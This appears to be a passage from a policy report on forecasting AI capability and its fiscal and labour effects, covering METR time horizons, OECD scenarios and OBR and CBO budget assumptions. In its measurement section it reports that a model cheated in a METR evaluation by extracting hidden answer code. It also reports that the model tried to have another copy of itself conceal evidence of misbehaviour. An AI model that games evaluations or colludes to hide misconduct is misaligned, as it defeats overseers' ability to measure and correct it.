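The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts in public every few months, so outsiders can see why they change. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

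The next revision, in April, went the other way. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Part of the change came from new measurements, and the rest from Kokotajlo's revised judgement that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be.

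The largest revision came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group member with the shortest timelines gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

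Estimates from METR did the most to change the group's minds. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% in every member's forecasting model.

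A planner should take the revision seriously, because people who had published a precise model admitted that it had failed and explained why they thought so. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and the group published quickly, warning that its modelling might contain errors. Its members also use the forecast to argue for a pause in AI development. A finance ministry could not rewrite its plans every time such a forecast moved by a year or more, but it could decide in advance what to do if several independent measurements supported the new date.

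### Agreement about AI, disagreement about the economy

Forecasts of AI's economic effects depend on both what AI will be able to do and how the economy will respond. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, asked respondents how likely each was, and then asked for growth and employment forecasts under each. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

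A made-up example shows why the separation is useful. Two economists expect growth of 2% without rapid progress in AI, and each gives rapid progress a 30% chance. One thinks it would raise growth to 6% and the other to 3%. Their overall forecasts are 3.2% and 2.3%, and they differ only because the economists disagree about how rapid progress would affect the economy. If both had expected 6% but put the chance of rapid progress at 40% and 10%, their forecasts would have been 3.6% and 2.4%, and the whole gap would have come from their views of AI.

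Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among respondents about long-run outcomes concerned the effects of highly capable AI, not how soon it would arrive. Economists on average gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Yet the median respondent in every group expected annual economic growth of only 2.5%, compared with the 2.0% that official and private forecasters typically expect over the medium term.

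Economists forecast growth of 3.5% even under rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. They also expected the share of adults in or seeking work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. The study attributes about half of this fall, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI. The economists' forecasts were much further apart under rapid progress than overall, so the modest central figure is very uncertain.

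The British office's Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have the same technology but opposite effects on jobs. They therefore reflect expert disagreement better than a set that differed only in the speed of AI would. Karger and colleagues also found disagreement about remedies, which better forecasts would not settle. Nearly 72% of economists supported retraining aimed at AI, but only 14% supported a job guarantee, while the public favoured both.

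### How wording moves the answers

The best-known example is a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every possible task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation becoming fully automatable, the date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people could do every job as well, and the second date should not have been 69 years later. The first date was also 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, conducted only a year before.

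A planner who saw only the answers to the first question would prepare for a change within the careers of people now at work, while one who saw only the answers to the second could leave the preparation to their grandchildren. The honest approach is to use both questions and report the gap between the answers.

Nobody will be able to measure objectively whether progress by 2030 was "rapid", so in LEAP's first wave the institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each description of progress in 2030. Researchers can score these predictions even though the concept is vague. The institute then reported the average expert's answer of 23% as the probability of rapid progress, and critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

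The critics were right, because panelists with very different expectations can give the same answer. A panelist who is certain that exactly 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, and so would one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. The first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", while the second sees a 23% chance. The institute corrected the wording. The new version, quoted in a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, is that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that reality is closest to the rapid scenario. In its 2026 question about artificial general intelligence, the institute avoided the problem by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will agree that it exists. The median expert gave an 80% probability that this will happen before 2100.

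The options offered can also steer people's answers. In Karger and colleagues' study, even "slow" progress meant that AI could handle half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and that robots could unload dishwashers in some homes. Respondents who expected less had no option that matched their view, although the researchers told them to choose whichever scenario fitted best on balance. This objection now seems weaker for software, since a day's work is no longer far beyond the best models, but it still applies to household robots. A scenario team that borrows such percentages should therefore copy the full descriptions as well as the labels.

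### What outsiders cannot see

Most forecasters work from published models and scores, but AI companies have newer models and records of how their staff use them. Todd dates the three-hour time horizon to April 2026, which would mean a model with this ability existed while LEAP's members were still forecasting that one would not arrive until December.

METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence so far of how much this matters. METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work. Their main measure, an index of benchmark scores, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other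 analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

Readers cannot judge which figure is best. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, which is plausible, was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to say whether its conclusions depended on anything withheld. Even with access to the removed evidence, researchers at both organizations remained very unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

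Access also changed what METR concluded about a company's public claims. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just under two. According to Brinsa, the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's staff agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An official who had read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect that they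 had.

Inside information can also point to slower progress. Naam, who found the large gaps between benchmarks and the companies' own work, also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations implied. A ministry therefore cannot correct for its lack of access by assuming the companies are always further ahead than they appear.

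The people with the best access also have the most at stake. A company gains from bold predictions when it is raising money, and may prefer to sound cautious when it faces new regulation. In his own comparison, Todd finds company leaders' predictions only slightly too optimistic. He thinks someone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done quite well. However, this is one writer's reading of an 18-month period of unusually fast progress, and equally optimistic predictions would be much less accurate in a slowdown. The economic study by Karger and colleagues offers some reassurance, because differences between its groups, which included AI company employees, were small compared with the disagreement within each group.

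Officials can still reduce the gap. When a government negotiates access to a company's data, it can ask for the same right METR has to say publicly whether its findings rest on withheld evidence. When it convenes a panel, it can ask members to declare their financial interests and any unreleased systems they have used.

### Why a panel is still better than one adviser

Panels have a good statistical argument in their favour. Suppose that each forecaster's error consists of a bias $b$ that everyone shares plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ forecasts then has an expected squared error of

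$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

A larger panel reduces the error that comes from differences between panelists, but not the error they share. In the spring of 2026, AI experts, superforecasters and the public all expected an 80% horizon of between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of the year. All three forecasts were too low, so most of the error was evidently shared.

Some individuals did better than the panel, but it would have been hard to pick them beforehand. Todd's estimate of six hours was closer than any group's median, but he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. A minister who relied on him alone would have been well prepared for the first development but badly prepared for the second.

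A panel's spread is more useful to a scenario team than its average. The median LEAP expert expected 33% on the hard programming problems by 2030, but a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%. A team that had based its fast scenario on the higher figure would have had a plan ready when the median forecast failed within weeks. The median expert's own forecast for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century, gives a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A pension fund and a school system could both test their plans against those two dates without agreeing on a date in between.

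A summary of expert forecasts, however, has to include the experts' disagreement. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a benchmark of human forecasting by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the full report included a passage on how far respondents disagreed about what this would mean, and that the institute's blog post reduced it to a single clause. Many respondents had argued that the benchmark favours AI because it has many questions about weather, sport and finance and gives AI systems repeated attempts. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a reason to play down AI forecasters, but its account of the missing passage is specific and easy to check. A minister who wants one number will probably see only the short version, so the range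 and the main reasons for it belong in the same sentence as the median.

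## Turning capability trends into a range of futures

Planners can also build a range of futures by extending a measured trend at several speeds. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, uses this approach to describe four futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members, but the OECD credits it with contributing to the International AI Safety Report 2026.

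### Four speeds of progress

In "Progress Stalls", the best systems of 2030 resemble those of 2025, though companies have built AI into more products. In "Progress Slows", AI completes well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, but people still set the tasks and review important decisions. In "Progress Continues", AI carries out many month-long professional projects on a computer with only general directions. In "Progress Accelerates", it matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive work, although robots still lag.

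Each of the four futures has a historical precedent. The speed of passenger aircraft levelled off at about 500 knots around 1960, and the discovery of new antibiotics slowed after the 1960s. Computer chips doubled in power roughly every two years for five decades, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster and faster as new methods arrived. These precedents make all four futures believable, but they don't help a planner judge which one AI will follow.

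Unlike the British scenarios, these describe only what AI can do, so a department has to add its own assumptions about adoption and jobs. Hobbs and colleagues rate AI on nine scales of ability, from language to robotics, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every scale. In the fastest future, AI reaches 5 on seven scales and 4 on the two physical ones.

The four main scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at their current relative rates. Eight variants relax this assumption. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", for example, AI improves at coding and mathematics, but the gains do not carry over to other work.

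The authors gave no probabilities because they considered the evidence too weak to rule out any of the four futures. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions, but the paper reports that the performance these experts expected in 2030 matched "Slows" and "Continues". A budget official will reasonably conclude that these two middle futures are more likely, so the paper does not entirely avoid judging likelihood.

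### The arithmetic

To make the scenarios concrete, Hobbs and colleagues projected the time horizon for software tasks forward. They started from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, with a horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success and 26 minutes at 80%. One sentence in the paper gives 217 minutes instead of 137, probably by mistake, since METR reports 2 hours and 17 minutes.

The authors took seven months as the current doubling time. "Continues" keeps it, and "Stalls" allows one more doubling and then none. In the other two scenarios, each doubling takes $r$ times as long as the one before, with $r = 1.3$ for "Slows" and $r = 0.9$ for "Accelerates". If the first doubling takes seven months, then $n$ doublings take

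$$T = 7 + 7r + \dots + 7r^{n-1} = \frac{7(r^n - 1)}{r - 1}$$

months. Solving for $n$ gives the number of doublings by a chosen date:

$$n = \frac{\ln\left(1 + (r-1)\,T/7\right)}{\ln r}$$

There are 58 months from August 2025 to June 2030. Under "Slows", that allows $n \approx 4.8$ doublings, and $26 \times 2^{4.76}$ is about 704 minutes, or roughly 12 hours. Under "Continues", it allows 8.3 doublings, which gives about 135 hours. Under "Accelerates", task length passes one month, the longest the authors were willing to project, after 10.7 doublings, which take 47 months.

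| Scenario | Time per doubling | 80% horizon in May 2026 | 80% horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 52 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Slows | Each takes 30% longer | 62 minutes | About 12 hours |
| Continues | Seven months | 63 minutes | About 135 hours |
| Accelerates | Each takes 10% less | 64 minutes | Over one month, from about mid-2029 |

The paper uses calendar months and 24-hour days, which are easy to mistake for working time. Its month is 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which would take someone who works 167 hours a month more than four months. For mid-2030, its "Continues" scenario gives a software horizon of 24 days at 50% success. That is eight doublings of 137 minutes, or 35,072 minutes, converted to 24-hour days. An official who read it as 24 working days would underestimate the horizon by a factor of three.

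### How far the assumptions move the curves

The authors call the 10% in "Accelerates" "relatively arbitrary", and the scenario's arrival date is sensitive to it. They calculate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, but not until 2034 if each were 3% faster. The formula also breaks down if extended too far. With $r = 0.9$, even an infinite number of doublings takes only $7/(1 - 0.9) = 70$ months, so the curve becomes infinite in June 2031.

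The "continues" scenario requires an assumption about which trend continues. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's January revision of its measurements, gives the doubling time since 2019 as 196 days, or about six and a half months rather than seven. Starting from the same 26 minutes, this raises the mid-2030 horizon from 135 hours to about 220. Since 2023 the doubling time has been 131 days, which would give about 4,900 hours, or nearly two and a half working years. A planner could fairly describe all three results as current progress continuing.

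### What happened next

By May 2026, nine months after GPT-5, the three curves that kept rising were still within two minutes of each other, so even a perfect measurement could not have shown which one AI was following. METR's figure for the Mythos preview that month was 186 minutes, nearly three times the value on the two fastest curves.

Part of this gap came from a change in the test. In January, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and corrected or removed some of the old ones. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model was the same. If its 80% horizon rose in proportion, the curves should have started from about 40 minutes instead of 26, and the fastest would have reached roughly 100 minutes by May, still little more than half of the measured figure.

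METR's estimates also have wide error bars. Its confidence interval for GPT-5 on the new suite runs from 117 to 480 minutes, so a single result above the curve would be weak evidence of faster progress. This uncertainty also makes it hard to say when AI left the "Stalls" path, which has a ceiling of 274 minutes at 50% success. METR estimated 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, two months before the OECD published the paper, but the interval for that estimate ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

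By November 2026, models had clearly outpaced the fastest OECD curve. According to Faisal's account of the update by Kinniment and colleagues, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached a horizon of about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The fastest OECD curve would have reached only 11 hours by then, and would not have reached a 40-hour working week until the late summer of 2027.

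"Slows" fares worse, because its 50% horizon in mid-2030 is only about 62 hours. A department that kept the original curve would assume less than one more doubling in the next three and a half years, so it should restart the curve from the present level instead. The story behind the scenario can still hold after this change, since Hobbs and colleagues allow for a future in which AI advances rapidly until 2027 and then plateaus.

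### Problems with the measurements

Restarting the capability curves requires a reliable estimate of current capability, which is increasingly hard to get. In May, METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours because the best models could already do most of the tasks. METR expected 31 of the tasks to take people eight hours or more, but it had human timings for only five of those and estimated the rest. The November suite adds much longer tasks.

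The human times are a further source of error. METR's testers lack the background knowledge of regular employees, so they probably take longer. METR also averages only the successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed ones raises the horizons by 28–47%. The trend itself could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

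Some models also cheat in evaluations. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting runs with cheating as failures, as METR normally does, gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, while discarding them gave 71 hours and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about 32 months of progress at the OECD's rate.

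Of the three figures, the strict one best suits a department that wants to know how much useful work AI can do, because an employer gains little from a program that only appears to pass its tests. A security agency should care about the cheating itself. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

A larger problem is that most of the tasks have answers a computer can check. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of capability clearly accelerated around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models to work through problems step by step and reward them for correct answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

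METR's November results support this caution. Newsroom America reports that the models, besides failing to design useful tests, did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two exercises, but Faisal notes that OpenAI found a similar gap in its own data. The pattern resembles the OECD's "AI as a Narrow Tool" variant, except that the narrow abilities have advanced much further than they would in a stalled future. A planner who used only the four main scenarios would miss this pattern, because in those scenarios abilities advance roughly in step.

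Results from inside the companies are lower still. Naam used benchmark scores to infer an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, and calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own research work and 177 times Google's. That implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, both shorter than GPT-5's on METR's tasks a year earlier. The comparison is rough, and critics told Naam that the companies' figures may include tasks nobody could complete and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both. Even so, a ministry should not rely on a software benchmark to estimate how soon AI could do its analysts' work.

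### Compute or algorithms

Planners also need to know what drives progress, because this determines which shortages could slow it. Hobbs and colleagues consider scale (larger models, more training data and more computing power, or "compute") the main driver of the last decade. They cite an estimate that scale accounted for 60–95% of the gains between 2012 and 2023 and better algorithms for the rest. They expect electricity to start limiting growth around 2030, when the largest training run might need 6 gigawatts. When Hobbs and colleagues wrote, all the data centres in the United States together used about 20 gigawatts.

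That estimate may understate what algorithms contribute now. It stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and measures only how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Over that period, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. Training compute grew about fourfold a year. Multiplying the two gives the growth in "effective compute", and the share that comes from algorithms, on a logarithmic scale, is

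$$\frac{\ln 2.8}{\ln 2.8 + \ln 4} \approx 43\%$$

This is slightly above the paper's range. If efficiency improved more than fourfold a year instead of 2.8-fold, algorithms would contribute more than compute, even if compute kept growing as fast as before.

Compute and algorithmic progress are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that some new algorithms may only emerge at larger scales of training, in which case a shortage of compute would slow algorithmic progress too. Hobbs and colleagues cite one analysis that supports this and another that finds compute limits unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

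The recent acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against the strongest version of the bottleneck argument. Davidson reasons that extra research labour from AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of compute, though a shortage could still come later. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking that conclusion.

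Planners should be cautious about using chips and power stations as their main guide to the pace of AI. If algorithms now contribute at least half of the gains, an electricity shortage in 2030 would slow progress less than the OECD paper implies, unless the new algorithms need ever larger training runs.

### What the curves can bound

Planners can turn a range of doubling times into a range of dates by plotting a curve for each doubling time. The OECD's limit of one calendar month is 4.2 doublings above a 50% horizon of 40 hours on software tasks in November 2026. AI would reach that limit in about February 2028 if the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, and in about April 2029 if progress fell back to the slower long-run rate of seven months per doubling. Both dates fall before 2030, and a department could prepare for both without deciding which doubling time to believe.

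These dates change fairly little if the starting point is wrong. ErnestScribbler's plausible systematic error, a factor of 2.3, amounts to 1.2 doublings, which would move the dates by four to eight months. Errors in the doubling time matter more because they compound. By mid-2030, the two rates give horizons that differ by a factor of more than 50.

The curves cannot show when the trend will end. METR considered fitting an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, but it had seen no sign of slowing. Without one, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where the curve levels off. Progress could stop next year near today's level, and the measurements so far would look the same. The case for a plateau has to come from arguments about compute, data or investment.

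The trend for software also does not apply to other kinds of work. Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated the time that a self-driving car can travel without human intervention, which was doubling only every 20 months. It reaches about one day by mid-2030 in both "Continues" and "Accelerates". A transport ministry would therefore see almost no difference between these two scenarios, though a regulator of software companies would have to treat them as very different.

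## Why officials and ministers want confident projections

A budget has to add up to a single total, so a finance ministry that receives a range of dates or growth rates must pick one. Officials and ministers also have political reasons to prefer a confident figure, and sometimes no figure at all.

### The rewards for sounding sure

The most direct pressure comes from the law, which requires the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's independent fiscal forecaster, to judge whether the government is likely to meet its own borrowing rules. A rule is either met or broken, so the OBR needs "a precise forecast for a set of very uncertain outcomes", as it explained in its October *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026). In that forecast, the government meets its main rule in 2029–30 with £15 billion to spare. Receipts and spending are each projected to be around £1.5 trillion by the end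 of the forecast, so an error of 1% in either could erase the margin.

Ministers have to justify spending to colleagues who want the money for something else. A retraining scheme worth somewhere between nothing and £10 billion is hard to defend when the alternative is a hospital with a known cost. Confident projections help with other arguments too. Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026) reports that the Trump administration cited expected productivity gains from AI when it demanded lower interest rates, as did Kevin Warsh, its nominee to chair the Federal Reserve.

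Admitting doubt also gives opponents something to quote. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a member of parliament asked the chancellor in August 2025 what she had discussed with the OBR about its decision to class AI's effect on productivity as uncertain. The question was mild, but it required a minister to answer for a forecaster's routine caveat.

Agencies, think tanks and consultancies compete for ministers' attention, and a large round number attracts more of it than a range. BCG's *The UK's £1 trillion AI opportunity methodology* estimates that AI could add between £400 billion and £1 trillion to British GDP over a decade, but uses only the higher figure in its title.

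### Manski's forms of false precision

The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions and estimates that rest on assumptions too weak to support them. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2020), he examined the incentives that economists cite to excuse the practice and concluded that they justify it in a few limited contexts at most. He also sorted the practice into types, most of which are easy to find in claims about AI and the economy.

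Conventional certitude is a prediction that people generally accept as true although it may not be. *Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2025) extends the idea to official American economic statistics. A recent British example is the Office for National Statistics' estimate of productivity growth between 2010 and 2024, which rose from 0.4% to 1.0% a year in September 2026, when the office published a new way of measuring working hours. This revision to past growth is three times as large as the yearly boost the OBR expects from AI.

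Duelling certitudes are contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions. The American debate over AI and the national debt produced an example in July 2026. Bove (2026), in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, reported that faster productivity growth could save $2.2 trillion, though longer lives and a shrinking workforce might offset some of the savings. Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, warned of $2.2 trillion in extra borrowing. It attributed the recent rise in productivity growth to firms shedding workers they had hoarded during the pandemic, and predicted that the rise would fade.

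The Chinese summary also shows illogical certitude, an unfounded conclusion based on an error in reasoning. It reports that none of six measures of AI use had a statistically significant link to productivity growth across industries, and treats this as proof that AI played no part, but noisy data can hide a real effect. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reaches a similar view more carefully. It finds that AI's effect on overall productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has older causes.

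The OBR's record comes close to wishful extrapolation, which means extending a result with assumptions that do not hold. According to its *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity*, the OBR cut its assumption for medium-term productivity growth from about 2.2% to 1¼% over ten years because growth kept falling short. The largest single cut came in November 2017, when the OBR began to give more weight to what had happened since the financial crisis, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters*.

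Manski's two other types are mixing science with advocacy, in which researchers choose assumptions to reach a conclusion they already hold, and exaggerated media reporting. The first is hard to prove because it depends on motive. False certainty does harm even when everyone means well. *The lure of incredible certitude* (Curry, 2018) quotes Manski's warning that policymakers who trust falsely certain predictions will see little value in further research, or in strategies such as diversification that help a society cope with uncertainty.

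### How £47 billion lost its conditions

When the British government launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, its press release said that AI's gains could be worth "up to" £47 billion a year to the economy if fully realised. It also attributed to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) an estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year "if AI is fully embraced". DCNN Magazine, a trade publication about data centres, dropped "up to" and reported that the gains "may be worth an average of £47 billion" every year for over a decade. Tech Monitor kept "up to" but left out the condition about embracing AI.

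In an earlier announcement, which the OECD keeps in its database of AI policies, the government had included more of the caveats. It said the effect would depend on how widely people developed and adopted AI, and that the gains could be gradual. The estimate came from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2024. Bloomberg's *IMF Expects UK Economy to Be Big Growth Winner From AI Boom* (2024) gives the IMF's range for Britain as 0.9% to 1.5% a year, and adds that AI would worsen income inequality. By January 2025 the claim no longer included the lower figure, the gradual timing or the inequality. At 0.9%, the same arithmetic would give about £28 billion.

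It is also unclear what the £47 billion measures. It is roughly 1.5% of a £3 trillion economy, so it appears to be the value of one year's extra growth. If productivity grew by an extra 1.5% every year, output after ten years would be $1.015^{10} - 1 \approx 16\%$ higher, which matches the largest gain in Bloomberg's report. If the gain stayed at £47 billion a year, output would be only about 1.5% higher. A reader could take the headline either way, and the two readings differ roughly tenfold by the end of the decade.

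Much work remains before AI is "fully embraced". In the IMF paper *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, Bellon, Deb and colleagues say the gains depend on infrastructure, financing, regulation, skills and open trade, and find bottlenecks in all five. In their model, halving regulatory constraints and expanding the supply of AI skills would together increase the output gains by two thirds.

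Policy documents can keep the caveats when they cite projections. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State* quotes the IMF's upper figure but says that the timing of the gains is highly uncertain. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI adoption plans* gives both ends of a newer OECD estimate, 0.4 to 1.3 points of extra productivity growth, worth £55 billion to £140 billion by 2030. A minister who uses that range should also say, as BCG points out, that the OECD's British scenarios assume AI will become more capable, whereas BCG's lower estimates use only what it can do already.

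### AI in Britain's official forecast

The OBR's central forecast assumes that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term, when total productivity growth reaches about 1.1%. The IMF's upper figure is more than seven times as large, partly because it describes full adoption, while the OBR must forecast the next five years. The OBR expects a larger effect later. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports the OBR's view that AI could add up to 0.8 points within ten years, mostly in the second half of the decade.

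There is little evidence for any particular number. In September 2026, 30% of British businesses reported using AI, up from 15% two years earlier. Output per worker in information and communication grew by 1.3% a year in the period to late 2024 and has grown by 7.6% a year since. But growth also rose in hotels and restaurants, from −3.3% to 3.2%, where AI has probably had much less effect. The OBR therefore cannot yet separate AI's contribution from a general recovery.

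The OBR calculates that borrowing in 2030–31 could be £50 billion lower if productivity growth were 0.5 points higher than forecast, and £40 billion higher if it were 0.5 points lower. In proportion, removing AI's 0.2 points could add as much as £16 billion to borrowing, slightly more than the government's £15 billion margin. The effect would probably be smaller, since the boost from AI builds up gradually and the fiscal rule applies a year earlier. The margin was just as fragile the year before, when City AM's *OBR risks being 'unreasonably pessimistic' as Reeves set to be given leeway* reported that a 0.1-point cut in the productivity forecast could wipe out the chancellor's £9.9 billion.

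A probability gives a calmer picture than the pass or fail verdict. The OBR puts the chance of meeting the rule at 56%, and says that a 60% chance would take a margin of about £25 billion and a 70% chance about £50 billion. These figures fit a simple formula,

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $m$ is the margin, $\sigma$ is the typical size of the error, and $\Phi$ converts the ratio into a probability under a bell curve. A $\sigma$ of about £97 billion reproduces all three. If the margin fell by £16 billion, the chance of success would drop from 56% to about 50%. In a budget speech, that would be the difference between keeping the rule and breaking it, although the odds would barely have moved.

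The OBR derives the ranges around its growth and inflation forecasts from its past errors and assumes that future errors will be similar. This treats uncertainty about the future as risk in Knight's sense, with probabilities that can be measured. The method works reasonably well for ordinary surprises, but no past error came from AI that transformed the economy. The OBR warns that future uncertainties are likely to differ from past ones.

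In July 2025 a member of parliament asked the Treasury to request a scenario in which AI speeds up productivity growth. The Treasury replied that such judgements belong to the OBR, according to Parallel Parliament's *Economic Situation* (2025). That November the OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (2025) set out alternative productivity scenarios and included an annex on AI.

### AI in American budget projections

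The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies the US Congress with non-partisan projections, assumes an even smaller productivity gain from AI than the OBR does. It aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law (CBO, 2026). Its February 2026 outlook includes faster productivity growth as more people use generative AI. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, report that the increase is 0.1 percentage points a year over the coming decade for businesses outside farming.

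Huxiu's summary puts the effect of 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth at about $300 billion over ten years. The $2.2 trillion in the same article therefore depends mostly on whether the recent rise in productivity lasts, and very little on CBO's allowance for AI. That allowance is also much smaller than the ordinary uncertainty in CBO's forecasts. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 alone will be between 0.5% and 3.9%.

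CBO also tests its budget projections against other economic conditions. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* presents four ten-year scenarios. All are unfavourable, and each adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to projected deficits of $24.4 trillion. CBO's 2025 analysis of long-term scenarios does include a favourable case, in which productivity grows 0.5 percentage points a year faster than projected.

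Dynan and her co-authors, one of whom used to run CBO, draw on that analysis for four AI scenarios that add to CBO's projections over 30 years.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to present income |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth |
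| Jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth |

CBO projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. In a scenario where everyone gains from AI, it ends up 39 percentage points lower. But 30 of those points arise because, under current law and the projection rules, government spending would not keep up with a faster-growing economy. Only two come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory, since Congress has usually let most kinds of spending grow in line with GDP. Anyone who confidently claims that AI will reduce the debt is therefore also assuming that future politicians will restrain spending.

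Dynan and colleagues accept that AI might have only small economic effects, but they leave that possibility out of their scenarios because it would raise few new questions for fiscal policy. It would still matter a good deal to a government that has already spent the gains it expected from AI.

### When doubt is convenient

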